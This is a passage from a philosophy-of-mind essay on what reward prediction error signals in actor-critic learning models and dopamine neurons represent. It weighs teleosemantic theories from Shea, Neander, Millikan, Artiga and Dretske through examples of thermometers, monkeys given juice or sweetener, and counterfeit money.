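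The two interpretations differ at the start of training, when the average payoff is already 0.5 but the estimate is still 0. When juice comes, δ = 1 − 0 = +1, and when it doesn't, δ = 0 − 0 = 0. If the signal represented how the payoff compared with the true average, these values should have been +0.5 and −0.5.

Imagine a learner whose signal always met this second condition. Its estimate would go up after juice and down by the same amount after no juice, so it would drift around 0 and never settle at 0.5. In general, if V is the estimate and W is the true average payoff,

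average of (r − W) = 0

average of (r − V) = W − V

The first signal cannot correct the estimate because it contains no information about it. The average of the second signal equals the amount by which the estimate falls short. The learner succeeds because its signal tracks the difference between the payoff and its own estimate, even though no single signal shows that the estimate was wrong. If a signal's truth condition is whatever explains the success of the system that uses it, then the truth condition of a signal used to correct an estimate must involve that estimate.

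The same case shows a limit on the imperative content. With α at 0.1, a burst at the juice would raise the estimate from its correct value of 0.5 to 0.55. According to Pain and Mann, when an error signal correctly indicates the error in a prediction, the resulting updates make predictions more accurate. For estimates of an average, this holds over many trials but not on every trial.

This argument also bears on whether δ represents a mismatch or a change in the system's own expectation, two contents we could not tell apart using the numbers. Both are meta-representational by Shea's condition, because their correctness conditions mention what the system's estimates represent. But the critic uses δ to alter the *earlier* estimate, and a rise in expectation would not by itself be a reason to do that. If a bus company announces an extra service for tomorrow, I expect more buses than I did yesterday,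 but yesterday's expectation needs correcting only if it was supposed to predict what I would learn today. So the critic's use of δ fits a mismatch better.

### Two thermometers

A signal that a system computes by subtracting one representation from another need not be about those representations. Suppose a device meant to cool a room subtracts the reading of an outdoor thermometer from the reading of an indoor one, and opens a vent whenever the result is positive. One day the indoor thermometer reads 22 when the room is at 19, and the outdoor thermometer correctly reads 20. The result is +2, so the vent opens and warmer air comes in.

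The device's output is correct if it is about the two readings, which differ by 2, but wrong if it is about the temperatures, because the room is 1 degree cooler than the air outside. The second interpretation explains both why the vent did the wrong thing here and why it usually succeeds, since opening it cools the room only when the air outside is cooler. So the output is about the temperatures, although the device has access to them only through the readings.

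Now suppose that someone puts both thermometers in the same tank of water at 20 degrees. The faulty one reads 23 and the good one reads 20, so the output is +3. The output used to control a vent, but now it drives a small motor that adjusts the faulty thermometer until the two agree. The content "the first place is 3 degrees warmer than the second" would be false, since both thermometers are in the same water. Yet the motor does what it should. Its success depends on one thermometer reading higher than the other at the same temperature, so here the output is about the readings.

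Both devices perform the same subtraction but use the output differently, so the subtraction can't determine what the output is about. An argument therefore can't move directly from how a system computes δ to the claim that δ is about a prediction. Shea's conclusion needs the further premise that the system uses δ to correct that prediction. This premise holds in his simplified model, where the error signal is used only to correct the estimates.

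In a full actor-critic learner, δ has both kinds of use. The critic resembles the motor, and the actor resembles the vent. The first juice in a monkey's training, for example, produces an error of +1 although the juice was bound to follow the cue. The critic correctly raises its estimate. The actor makes the monkey more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do just before the juice, although repeating it will bring no more juice. Reading δ as a mismatch with the old estimate makes the signal true and explains the critic's success, while reading it as a real improvement in the monkey's prospects makes the signal false and explains the actor's mistake. A theory that derives content from use must then either assign two contents to the same burst or find a reason to ignore the critic or the actor.

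Correlation will not settle this question, because in both thermometer devices the output correlates at least as closely with the readings as with the temperatures. This is because the temperatures affect the output only through the readings. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, use a similar point to criticise theories that define content by statistical dependence alone. In their example, a person sees a moving red object. One part of the visual system registers its colour and another its motion, and a later state combines the two. By a theorem of information theory, if X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than about Y. The later state therefore carries at least as much information about the two earlier brain states as about the object, and a theory based on correlation has no good reason to say that it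 represents the object.

Sebastián and Artiga also describe the reverse problem, in which a meta-representation correlates better with an outside object than with the representation it is about. This can happen if something that usually accompanies red objects sometimes triggers the meta-representation without the person first registering red. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith has proposed an extra rule, that a state cannot represent anything that a computational description of the system already relates it to. The rule gives the right answer for the red object and the vent, but it would give the wrong answer for the motor. It would also prevent δ from being about V in any system that computes δ from V, however the system used the result.

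### Evaluation instead of representation

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations. On this view, they are evaluations that give the receiving system information about how well it is predicting. An evaluation has a size and a direction, and it can be mistaken by exaggerating the discrepancy, which Figdor calls pessimistic, or by understating it, which Figdor calls optimistic.

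One objection to Shea is that the imperative seems optional. A system that receives an error may revise its predictions, act to change its situation, or ignore a small error, and it is unclear what an optional instruction would be. Figdor also argues that truth and falsity are too coarse. If the signal represents that a prediction is false, then a nearly right prediction and a wildly wrong one count equally as false, although they call for very different responses. These systems also send no error signal when a prediction is right, yet a signal whose function was to represent whether predictions are accurate should be just as useful in that case.

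These objections are mainly about predictive coding, a theory on which the brain saves effort by passing on only what it did not predict, and they have less force against δ. In the lever model, the update always follows, and its size is always proportional to δ. When the prediction is right, the program still passes on a 0, and dopamine neurons keep firing at their resting rate. The complaint about coarseness leaves out the size of the difference, which is part of Shea's indicative content. "The estimate exceeds the feedback by 1" and "the estimate exceeds the feedback by 10" have different correctness conditions, even though each is simply true or false.

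The two views are closer than they seem. Figdor counts an error signal as mistaken when the difference it encodes is not the actual difference between the prediction and the input. This correctness condition refers to what was predicted, so the signal is a meta-representation by Shea's test. Figdor would object that treating a difference as something a signal can match commits us to strange objects. But a bank statement can correctly show that an account is £50 short of its minimum balance without anyone having to believe in a special object called a shortfall.

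### Prediction errors in general

Pain and Mann extend Shea's conclusion from reward to perception. They work with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain consists of layers of models, each predicting the activity of the one below it. The lower model produces an error signal and the higher model consumes it. The higher model's function is to reduce prediction error over the long run. Pain and Mann apply their test of success and conclude that the error signal is about how far off the earlier prediction was. Their conclusion depends on the brain containing such layers, which they do not regard as settled.

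Extending Shea's account to predictive processing requires one change. In Shea's model, the error signal is about a single stored number, the expected reward for an action. A predictive processing system has models of many causes and their probabilities, and one error signal could hardly be about the accuracy of a whole model. Pain and Mann therefore take the signal to be about the particular prediction that the model sent. They describe predictive processing systems as actor-critic systems that multi-task, and see no special reason to deny that these systems have meta-representations if Shea's system does.

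Pain and Mann's treatment of one example doesn't quite fit this conclusion. A person wakes at night, sees what looks like a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Pain and Mann assign the content "there is a sinister figure" to both the first predictions and the first prediction errors. But that content is about the room, not a prediction. It is false because there is no figure, while "the prediction missed by this much" could be true at the same moment. Their general account supports giving the errors the content about the prediction, and it is hard to see what would support giving them both.

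Pain and Mann also consider an objection to the whole approach. If error signals make the brain's models accurate, then first-order representations seem to depend on meta-representations, but surely a system must represent something before it can represent that representation. They reply that how a representation gets its content is separate from how it stays accurate. A model gets its content from a resemblance between its structure and the structure of causes and probabilities in the world, and error signals only improve this resemblance. Evolution could have given the brain a structure that roughly resembles the world before any signals arrive, and experience could then refine it. The calibrated thermometer shows that the distinction is reasonable, since its reading was already about the water's temperature before the motor corrected it.

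The reply is harder to apply to reward, because a single stored number has almost no structure that could resemble anything. A set of numbers has some, since the order of the estimates for several levers can match the order of their payoffs. In Shea's model, the estimates also guide choices directly, and those choices go well when the estimates match what the levers pay. The content of the estimates can therefore be explained without mentioning δ.

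However, in many actor-critic learners the critic's estimates, V, don't guide choices directly. The actor has its own settings, and the system uses V only to compute δ. If use determines content, V would then depend on δ for its content, while on Shea's account we have to mention V to specify the content of δ. I don't think this makes the account circular, as long as we can explain the system's success without first assigning a content to δ. The explanation is that the actor's choices improve most reliably when V is close to the true expectation, because δ then comes closest to distinguishing actions that improve the system's prospects from those that don't. This relates V to the world through the choices it helps to improve, so we can specify the content of V first and the content of δ afterwards.

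### What δ inherits from r and V

Suppose Shea is right that a signal of +0.9 represents that an earlier estimate fell short of the feedback by 0.9. To state this content in full, we have to say what was being estimated, which could be juice, calories, sweetness or something more abstract. If δ is instead about a real improvement in the animal's prospects, we have to say what the animal now has better prospects of getting. On either reading, the content of δ depends on what r and V are about.

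Researchers disagree even about what the reward term, r, corresponds to. Slides by de Font Reaulx contrast two views. On the nativist view, reward corresponds to innate, simple signals from things such as food, sex and harm. On the goal-based view, it corresponds to achieving acquired goals, such as truth, fairness or the well-being of one's children. Suppose a father hears that his daughter has unexpectedly recovered from an illness, and the news produces a large positive δ. On the goal-based view, the signal can concern her well-being directly. On the nativist view, it concerns innate rewards that the news has led him to expect. The equation and the size of the signal could be the same on both views.

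The choices for r and V are not independent, because V estimates a sum of future values of r. If r is about calories, V must be too. Otherwise the subtraction would be like subtracting litres from kilometres. So if a theory leaves five candidates for the content of r, it leaves five for r and V together, not twenty-five, but it still leaves at least five for δ.

If δ is about what a prediction represents, any uncertainty about the prediction's content also applies to δ's content. We could avoid this by describing δ only in terms of the system's internal states, and it would be true to say that the number stored in V went up by 0.9, whatever that number is about. But δ's content would then concern only the form of another representation, like the remark about the dot-matrix printer, and δ would no longer meet Shea's condition for meta-representation.

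The word "feedback" in Shea's account is also ambiguous. It could mean the payoff that the system registers or the payoff that actually arrives. If r is about nourishment, then with the unpredicted sweetener the estimate differs from the registered payoff by 1 but equals the nourishment received, since both are 0. The signal is therefore false if the comparison is with the nourishment itself. The blog post about *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* describes the error as concerning a relationship between representations of expected and actual reward, which fits the registered payoff.

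We have to work out what r is about before we can say fully what δ is about. Even a recording that matches the equation perfectly can't show what r is about. If juice, calories and sweetness always arrived together in fixed proportions, r, V and δ would take the same values whether r was about the juice, the calories or the sweetness.

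## Choosing among conditions that always occurred together

Juice, calories and sweetness mostly occurred together in the fruit that monkeys' ancestors ate. For simplicity, suppose that fruit juice was the only sweet thing those ancestors ever tasted, and that it always nourished them. Suppose also that natural selection gave their descendants a mechanism that produces a reward of r = 1 in response to a sweet mouthful. An experimenter now gives one of these descendants a calorie-free sweetener, and again r = 1. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether r represents juice, nourishment or sweetness, which always occurred together in the monkeys' history.

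### Fodor's argument

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor restates his argument about the frog. If all the flies are black dots, then selecting mechanisms that catch flies also selects mechanisms that catch black dots. Similarly, if everything that tasted like juice to an ancestral monkey was juice, then a monkey that got a reward signal from juice also got one from "juice or anything that tastes like it". Both descriptions apply to the same mouthfuls, so a signal for either would have led to the same meals and the same surviving offspring.

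A person can select for one of two properties that coincide. Fodor's example is Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias with elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices, but Granny selects for price, not roots, because she has price in mind. If short-rooted zinnias began to sell better, she would breed those. Natural selection can't have either property in mind. Fodor concludes that if it distinguishes between coinciding conditions as Granny does, it already has the feature of thought that teleosemantics is meant to explain, and that if it doesn't, it can't give a signal one content rather than the other.

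The usual reply is that causes can determine what a trait was selected for, without Granny's intentions. By Fodor's own counterfactual test, selection favoured frogs *for* snapping at flies only if it would not have favoured them in similar worlds where most of the black dots were pellets. He doubts that natural selection could settle such questions, but they seem to have answers in the monkeys' case. If most sweet things in the forest had lacked calories, monkeys that kept returning to them would have gone hungry, and selection would not have favoured the mechanism. So selection depended on the calories, which feed an animal whether or not anyone intends them to.

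But the test gives the same result for sweetness. If fruit had been nourishing but tasteless, the mechanism would not have responded to it, and selection would not have favoured the mechanism then either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with an example from Neander. A gene alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then climb to richer pasture, which improves its health and its chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the monkeys' mechanism responded to sweetness, which brought them back to the fruit, which fed them. Asking what caused selection to favour the mechanism therefore doesn't single out sweetness or nourishment, because both contributed to the same causal process.

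Causes eliminate some rival contents. "Juice or saccharin" covers every mouthful in the monkeys' history, but only because the forest had no saccharin. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* points out that Fodor could as well have chosen "mosquito or flying pig", and that excluding such artificial properties is a general problem in philosophy, which theories of content need not solve alone. Neander's answer to a related puzzle suggests how to exclude them here. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before 2040, or else is blue. An animal that responded to grue as such would have to change its responses in 2040, so it would need something like a calendar. Similarly, a mechanism that responded to "juice or saccharin" as such would have to treat saccharin differently from other sweeteners, and the monkeys' mechanism doesn't.

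"Anything that tastes like juice" is a more serious rival, because taste caused every response. But if the phrase means anything that puts this monkey in the same taste state as juice does, the signal can never be wrong, because whatever triggers the state qualifies. For error to be possible, the property must belong to the substance, such as having molecules of a shape that the tongue's sweet receptors normally respond to. "Sweetness" below refers to this property.

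Lawrence Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* answers Fodor by denying that coinciding descriptions are interchangeable in evolutionary theory. Only some descriptions show how a representation solved a problem the animal faced, and fields such as foraging theory, which studies how animals search for food, need those descriptions to generalise. Getting enough energy was a problem for the monkeys, and getting something sweet into the mouth was only a way to solve it. Neander and Millikan disagree about whether a signal's content should match the problem or the feature of the world that the animal used to solve it. Shapiro's argument favours nourishment only if the content should match the problem.

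### What the producer responds to

Martinez sets out Neander's rule in *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's 2017 book of the same name. The rule is that a sensory state has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to Cs, and in virtue of their being C. Neander calls this a response function, a function of being caused by one thing to do another. For example, many animals have a gland that produces melatonin, which makes them sleepy, in response to dimming light. Producing it at random or at dawn would have been less useful, so selection could favour the response together with its trigger.

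The phrase "in virtue of their being C" separates sweetness from nourishment. The tongue responds as before when a sweetener replaces the sugar in a drink, but it doesn't respond if the drink keeps the calories and loses the taste. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, another discussion of the book, says that on her principle perceptual representations must normally be causally sensitive to what they represent. So r = 1 represents something sweet, and it is correct when the drink contains the sweetener.

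The signal can still be wrong on this view. A damaged taste nerve might fire and produce r = 1 when nothing sweet is in the mouth. Neander's treatment of the frog allows for the same kind of error, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. On her view, however, a healthy monkey does not make a mistake when it enjoys a sweetener.

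This answer depends on how the monkey's brain computes r. If signals from the gut, which depend on calories, also contribute to r, the mechanism is sensitive to nourishment, and Neander's rule no longer excludes nourishment. The content might then involve both sweetness and nourishment, and a theorist would have to find out how much each contributes before saying what r = 1 requires.

Neander intends her theory for sensory and perceptual states, which δ may not be, but her test can still be applied to it. Suppose a monkey has learned that a green light predicts juice worth 1, so the light produces a burst of +0.9. If the monkey is trained with a blue light instead, the burst after learning is the same. If the light stays green but the juice is halved, the burst after training falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45. The producer of δ is therefore sensitive to how much reward the light predicts, whatever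 the light looks like. Neander's test thus favours a sensory feature as the content of r but a quantity as the content of δ.

Neander's book also proposes that a system can acquire the function of responding to a whole range of values at once if relations among its states match relations among the things they represent. She uses this to explain how someone can perceive a shade of blue that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an error of exactly +0.37 can have a definite content even if no monkey's brain has ever produced one, because it falls between +0.3 and +0.4 in a series whose order and spacing match those of whatever δ represents. On this proposal, if a damaged brain produced a smaller burst for a larger improvement, the signals would be mistaken even if each occurred only when something had improved.

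Martinez objects that Neander relies on precise causes to make content precise, although causal claims are themselves imprecise. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that the toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and colleagues, whose 1959 experiments gave philosophers the example of the frog, described "a system for detecting an accessible bug". Similarly, one could say that the monkey's tongue responds to sugar by responding to the shape of its molecules. Swapping sugar for a sweetener shows which property makes the difference, but Neander still has to explain why that test should determine content rather than the looser way of speaking.

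Martinez's other objection applies to dopamine. A gland may have the function of producing melatonin at night, while the melatonin's function may be just to cause sleepiness, not to carry information about the time. Similarly, some neurons may have the function of releasing dopamine when things go better than predicted, while the dopamine's function is to change connections between other neurons. To connect that effect to a content, one has to look at the mechanisms that use it.

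### What the consumer needs

On Millikan's theory, a signal represents the condition that explains how its consumers performed their functions in the past. The explanation should be the least detailed one that still works, which excludes background facts such as gravity. The consumers of r are the parts of the brain that use it to compute δ, and so to correct estimates and change actions. If their function is to make the animal repeat what benefits it, they succeeded when r = 1 occurred with nourishment. So r = 1 represents something nourishing, and the signal is false when the monkey drinks the sweetener. If the monkey eats a nourishing but tasteless paste, r = 0 is also false, although Neander would count it as correct.

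δ can correct an error in V but not an error in r. Suppose a light always precedes the sweetener. After training, V(light) = 1, and when the sweetener arrives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. On Millikan's view, r is too high by 1 on every trial, and so is V(light), the monkey's estimate of the nourishment to come. Because the two errors are equal, the learning rule doesn't change the estimate. Both errors could last for the rest of the monkey's life unless some other process, such as a signal from the gut, lowered r.

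Some philosophers find permanent error of this kind implausible. In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way" and that the kimu do not represent red at all. Yet kimu with the mutation would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf, even if they had never seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one.

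Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf, and the philosopher Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at something red. Similarly, one could argue that getting food is a better reason for the monkey to press a lever than tasting something sweet. But people buy diet drinks knowing that they contain no calories, and most would say that the taste is reason enough. If r represented nourishment, it would contradict what these people believe about every sip. That is possible, since optical illusions persist in people who know they are illusions, but these people's behaviour doesn't support the view that r represents nourishment rather than sweetness.

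Millikan's theory also risks making contents too specific. A fly nourished a frog only if the fly carried no infection, and catching it was useful only if no crow stood nearby. Juice, likewise, was useful only if it was free of disease and no leopard was near, so perhaps r = 1 means "something nourishing and free of disease, with no leopard about". Millikan restricts content to conditions that vary with the signal according to a mapping rule, which constrains a graded signal more than the frog's. Under a simple rule, r = 2 should correspond to twice as much of something as r = 1. Nourishment can double, but the absence of a leopard cannot. The size of r therefore cannot measure that absence, though the absence could still be required for the signal to be true.

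It is also difficult to say which quantity the mapping rule should pair with r. A second cup of juice contains as many calories as the first, but it benefits a full animal less. A consumer that guides the animal's choices would therefore do better if r were smaller for the second cup. So r has to match the benefit of the calories to this animal now, which is more abstract than any amount of food. On this reading, a full monkey whose brain still produces r = 1 for juice has overestimated that benefit, even though the juice is real and nourishing.

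The benefit may also come much later. As the encyclopedia notes in discussing Papineau's theory of desire, someone might want sex but not babies, although babies matter for fitness. If the content of r included reproduction, the r produced by mating would be false whenever no offspring followed. To avoid this, a follower of Millikan needs a reason to say that r represents an earlier benefit.

### Artiga's proposal and the size of the signal

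One option is to combine all the candidates into a single content. The philosopher Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, and r = 1 could likewise represent sweet, nourishing juice. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that a theory has to give plausible contents as well as determinate ones. As Neander points out, a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would be determinate. A graded signal raises a further problem, because the combined content must also specify whether the number measures sweetness, nourishment or volume. These quantities can differ, since a large, weak drink has more volume than a small, strong one but tastes less sweet to the monkey.

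Artiga starts from Millikan's theory and proposes that, among the properties it doesn't rule out, the content is the one that best explains why the others tend to occur together. His main example is a set of neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of the visual field. These neurons direct the dragonfly's flight, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose dragonflies ate only mosquitoes. Then whatever they caught was a mosquito, small, nutritious and not poisonous. Given how mosquitoes develop, being a mosquito explains why the prey was small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it was nutritious. Being a mosquito explains many more of the other properties than any of them does, so on Artiga's proposal the neurons represent a mosquito.

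The same method gives a plausible result for honeybees, which collect water and let it evaporate to cool their nests. The liquid evaporates and cools the nest because it is water, and biologists describe these bees as foraging for water. Artiga argues that contents such as water also help to explain behaviour, because they identify what connects the properties that an animal detects, handles and uses.

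In the simplified history of the monkeys, the rule selects fruit juice, because being fruit juice explains why the mouthful was wet, nourishing and harmless. Sweetness may not be a candidate, since Artiga leaves out conditions that mattered only because they triggered the signal. The three theories then disagree about when r = 1 is true.

| What happens when r = 1 | Something sweet (Neander) | Something nourishing (Millikan) | Fruit juice (Artiga) |
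|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey drinks fruit juice | T | T | T |
| The monkey drinks sugar dissolved in water | T | T | F |
| The monkey drinks a sweetener without calories | T | F | F |
| A damaged taste nerve fires while the mouth is empty | F | F | F |

If we choose juice as the content, the signal is false when the monkey drinks sugar water, even though sugar water is a good meal and the monkey would benefit from learning to come back for more. This problem is less severe under a more realistic history. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers. None of these insects explains the presence of another, so Artiga accepts the content "an aphid or a mosquito or a leafhopper" and so on, and says that "there is a bug" would be approximately right. Similarly, if the monkeys' ancestors also ate honey and nuts, r would represent juice or honey or nuts.

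If juice were the only food, Artiga's rule would still work when we take the size of the signal into account, because the amount of juice explains the amount of sugar and the amount of nourishment. With several foods, r = 1 might go with a mouthful of juice, a lick of honey or two nuts, and r = 2 with twice as much of any of these. No amount of any one food fits every case, but the amount of benefit from the food does. Yet the rule always rejects benefit, the one property that changes with the size of the signal, because the food explains the benefit and not the reverse.

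A defender could make the content determinate by giving each signal size its own list of foods and amounts, but the learner's arithmetic would then be hard to understand. The brain would have to subtract "a lick of honey or two nuts" from "a mouthful of juice", which makes no sense unless the items have something measurable in common. If they do, that common measure is a better candidate for the signal's content than the list.

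The rule helps even less with the burst at a light. The light and the juice occur together because the experimenter's program delivers both. The program explains the pairing, but the rule applies only to conditions that explain the consumer's success, and that success depends on juice following the light, whatever the reason. Artiga says that when no condition on the list explains the others, his rule leaves the whole list in place. His proposal suits signals that track a kind of object or substance, where one underlying nature produces many useful properties, and neither r nor δ seems to be such a signal.

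### Reward or a sign of reward

A light that predicts juice worth 1 on the next step produces a burst of +0.9. An unexpected drop of juice worth 0.9 produces a burst of the same size, since δ = 0.9 + 0 − 0 = +0.9. One might conclude that the burst has the disjunctive content "reward or a sign of reward".

The content "reward or a sign of reward" doesn't fit the signal, because a fully predicted reward is still a reward but produces no burst. Changing the content to "unpredicted reward or an unpredicted sign of reward" handles that case, but not cases where the two arrive together. Suppose a drop worth 0.5 arrives unexpectedly, along with a light that predicts another 0.5 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.95. Both halves of the disjunction are true, but explaining why the burst is 0.95 requires adding the two amounts, which the disjunction doesn't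 do.

The amounts can also cancel. Suppose a monkey expects juice worth 1 in two steps' time, so its present estimate is 0.9. It unexpectedly receives a drop worth 0.9 and, at the same moment, hears a tone that has always meant the later juice won't come. Now δ = 0.9 + 0 − 0.9 = 0. An unpredicted reward has arrived, so "unpredicted reward or an unpredicted sign of reward" is true, yet the neuron should stay at its resting rate. Zero is also the right result for learning, because the drop is worth exactly as much as the discounted later juice, and the monkey's estimate needs no correction.

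The way the critic uses the signal also supports reading its content as a single quantity. With α = 0.5, an error of 0.9 raises the earlier estimate by 0.45, whether a light or a drink caused the error. In both cases, the change helps because the earlier state led to more than the monkey had estimated. An imaginary vervet call that sends monkeys into thick bushes, where leopards can't reach them and eagles can't see them, is different. Hiding there works against each predator for a different reason, so "leopard or eagle" would be a reasonable content. Neander's test also supports the single-quantity reading. If the drop becomes worth 0.2 more and the discounted value of what follows falls by 0.2, δ doesn't change, so its producer is sensitive to the total.

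The total is an amount of one thing, even though r is a payoff that has arrived and γV(s′) is an estimate of payoffs to come. Similarly, if £1 next year is worth 90p to someone today, then £90 in cash and a reliable promise of £100 next year are both worth £90 to that person. In their accounts, "£90" means an amount of value, already discounted for any delay, rather than "cash or a promise".

On this view γ sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward, and we can ask whether that weight is right. If r and V concern benefit to the animal, future food should count for less when rivals often steal it or the animal may not survive to eat it. Suppose food that is one step away reaches the animal 90% of the time, and delay does not otherwise reduce its benefit. An animal with γ = 0.5 would then produce a burst of +0.5 at the light when the real improvement was 0.9. Because the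 burst is too small, the animal will put too little effort into finding such lights. If the signal had the disjunctive content instead, the burst would not be a mistake, because a sign of reward did appear.

### Whether food, water and money have anything in common

Food, water and, in people, money all drive the signal. "Reward" could name a property they share or be shorthand for a list. The neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded responded similarly to apple and juice, but later recordings would have to show whether dopamine places very different rewards on one scale. Even if it does, that would not show that the rewards have anything in common outside the brain.

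Sugar, water and banknotes have no sensory feature in common. Receptors that respond to sugar don't respond to water as such, and a banknote resembles neither. On Neander's approach, the states close to the senses would have separate contents, such as "something sweet" and "something wet". The state r comes after these and combines them, weighted by whether the animal is hungry or thirsty. Because r hardly responds to water once the animal has drunk its fill, even an account that treats r's content as a list can't simply include "water" as an entry.

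The list also needs exchange rates between its items. If r = 1 means "one sip of water or two bites of apple", something has to determine those amounts. If the animal's own responses set the rates, the rates cannot be wrong, because whatever amount produces r = 1 is the right amount. The rates can be wrong if they depend on how much each item benefits the animal, but then benefit is a property the items share, and the list is unnecessary.

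A choice between two levers shows why it matters that the rates can be wrong. Suppose one lever gives food that does an animal 2 units of good, and the other gives water that does it 1 unit. If r matches these benefits and the animal chooses in proportion to its estimates, it will press the food lever two thirds of the time. If a fault in its sense of thirst makes r = 2 for the water as well, it will press each lever half the time and eat too little. If r represents benefit, the signal for water is too high by 1, and this error explains the animal's losses. If r represents only that some food or water from the list has arrived, both signals are true and the losses are left unexplained. This is the kind of reason Millikan's theory gives for taking the content to be something useful to the animal. It supports benefit better than calories, since water has no calories.

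The common property should not be "whatever the system treats as reward", because a signal with that content could never be false. "Whatever puts this monkey in the same taste state as juice" was ruled out for the same reason. Food, water and money all have the property of being treated as reward in a person whose r responds to them, but so does the sweetener, and so would a damaged nerve.

Money is harder, because people haven't used it long enough for natural selection to have favoured a response to it. Millikan's account of derived functions doesn't require such a history. An octopus has mechanisms that match its colour to its surroundings, and the pattern they produce on a particular patch of seabed has the function of hiding the octopus there, even if no octopus has rested on that patch before. Likewise, the mechanisms that learn values have the function of matching estimates to the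 benefits that follow, so their estimate for a £20 note has the derived function of matching what that note will bring. Money then affects δ through V, as a light does, and need not be on the list of rewards.

A counterfeit note shows how the candidate contents differ. Suppose someone finds a convincing fake £20 note on the pavement, and δ rises. The signal is correct if it is about how the note looks, but wrong if it is about money. If it is about better prospects of benefit, it is correct when a shop accepts the note and wrong when every shop refuses it. The burst would be the same size in all these cases, so measuring it can't show which content the signal has. Its size would also be the same whether money entered through r, with r = 0.9 and no further value, or through V, with r = 0 and γV(s′) = 0.9.

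The dispute between the nativist and goal-based views of reward is partly about whether money enters through V. If r responds only to innate rewards, biological benefit is a plausible common property, and the argument from the two levers supports it. If r also responds directly to acquired goals, biological benefit covers much less of what r responds to. A prisoner on hunger strike may get a large positive δ from hearing that the protest is going well, although continuing it could be fatal. This signal would be badly wrong if r were about biological benefit, but it could be exactly right if r were about progress towards the prisoner's goal. However, such progress would have no obvious unit in common with a sip of water.

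## Choosing how far from the signal its content lies

Sweetness and nourishment are properties of the same mouthful of juice. But the mouthful also has effects, some in the monkey's nervous system before the dopamine burst and others in its body and its life afterwards. Any of these events might be what r and δ are about. For one sip they are, roughly in order of distance from the signal:

- **Receptor firing:** cells on the tongue respond to the sugar.
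- **Sweet taste:** the brain enters the state that sweet things normally produce.
- **Juice:** the drink is in the mouth.
- **Absorbed sugar:** the gut takes up the sugar over the following minutes.
- **Energy balance:** the body's supply of fuel moves closer to what it needs.
- **Reproductive success:** a well-fed monkey has more offspring.

If the juice is unexpected, the juice, the receptor firing and the taste all come before the burst and help cause it, and the monkey absorbs the sugar only later. If a light has announced the juice, the burst comes at the light, before anything on the list has happened. The frog's case involved only things that had already happened, such as the fly and its image on the retina. A theory of δ also has to specify whether a signal can be about something that hasn't happened yet.

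Since δ takes its subject from r, a burst at the light concerns absorbed sugar if r does.

### Triggers that vary while the object stays the same

In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can rule out the causes closest to the senses as the content of a signal. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* reconstructs and defends this argument. Dretske concedes that if an animal has only one way of detecting something, like a worm with a patch of light-sensitive cells under its skin, there is no principled way to say whether the animal's internal state represents the thing or the stimulation it causes. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce a state R. R can't be about the image or the sound, because each can produce R without the other.

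The signal could still mean "snake image or snake sound". Dretske answers that the rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, so the list of triggers has no fixed end. Only the snake stays the same as the list grows. Garson adds that evolution gave the rat a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli learning adds to the list, rather than to any particular list.

Dretske's argument fits the burst at the light. Monkeys can learn that a green light, a blue light or a tone predicts juice, so none of these is a permanent part of the signal's content. But each cue affects δ only through V, so V changes every time. The argument therefore rules out the eyes and ears as the place where the content lies, but the content could still lie inside the head. The argument also doesn't place r's content any farther away if r depends only on the tongue. Learning changes which events lead the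 monkey to expect a sweet taste, but not what produces r once the taste arrives, so r is in the same position as the worm's patch of cells.

On Dretske's later theory (1988), a state has the function of indicating something if learning put the state in control of behaviour because it indicated that thing. The state that registers the green light came to control the monkey's reaching because it indicated juice, so it represents juice. In a reinforcement learner, however, δ drives this learning and doesn't get its own function from it, so that function must come from natural selection. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) raises a further difficulty about how strong a correlation indication requires. If the correlation during learning must be perfect, a light that juice follows half the time doesn't indicate juice at all. If a weaker correlation is enough, the same state indicates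 juice, sweetness and calories, each to some degree.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, relies on perceptual constancy instead. An object 1 cm high casts an image 2 degrees high on a toad's retina when it is far away and 32 degrees high when it is close, yet the same cells in the toad's brain respond. These responses have the object as a common cause, but no single pattern on the retina. Schulte requires the content to be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes, which excludes "this pattern or that pattern or …". If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them. Schulte imagines toads that need potassium and hunt insects that turn red after eating it. On this account, the toads represent something red, because the redness is a more immediate cause than the potassium.

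Garson replies that the part about constancy is Dretske's argument restricted, without explanation, to one sense at a time, and that the ban on disjunctions is ad hoc. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that constancy helps only if the animal's ancestors used it. If they had lived in unvarying light, the same pattern on the retina would have accompanied every successful catch, and the argument could not rule out that pattern as the content.

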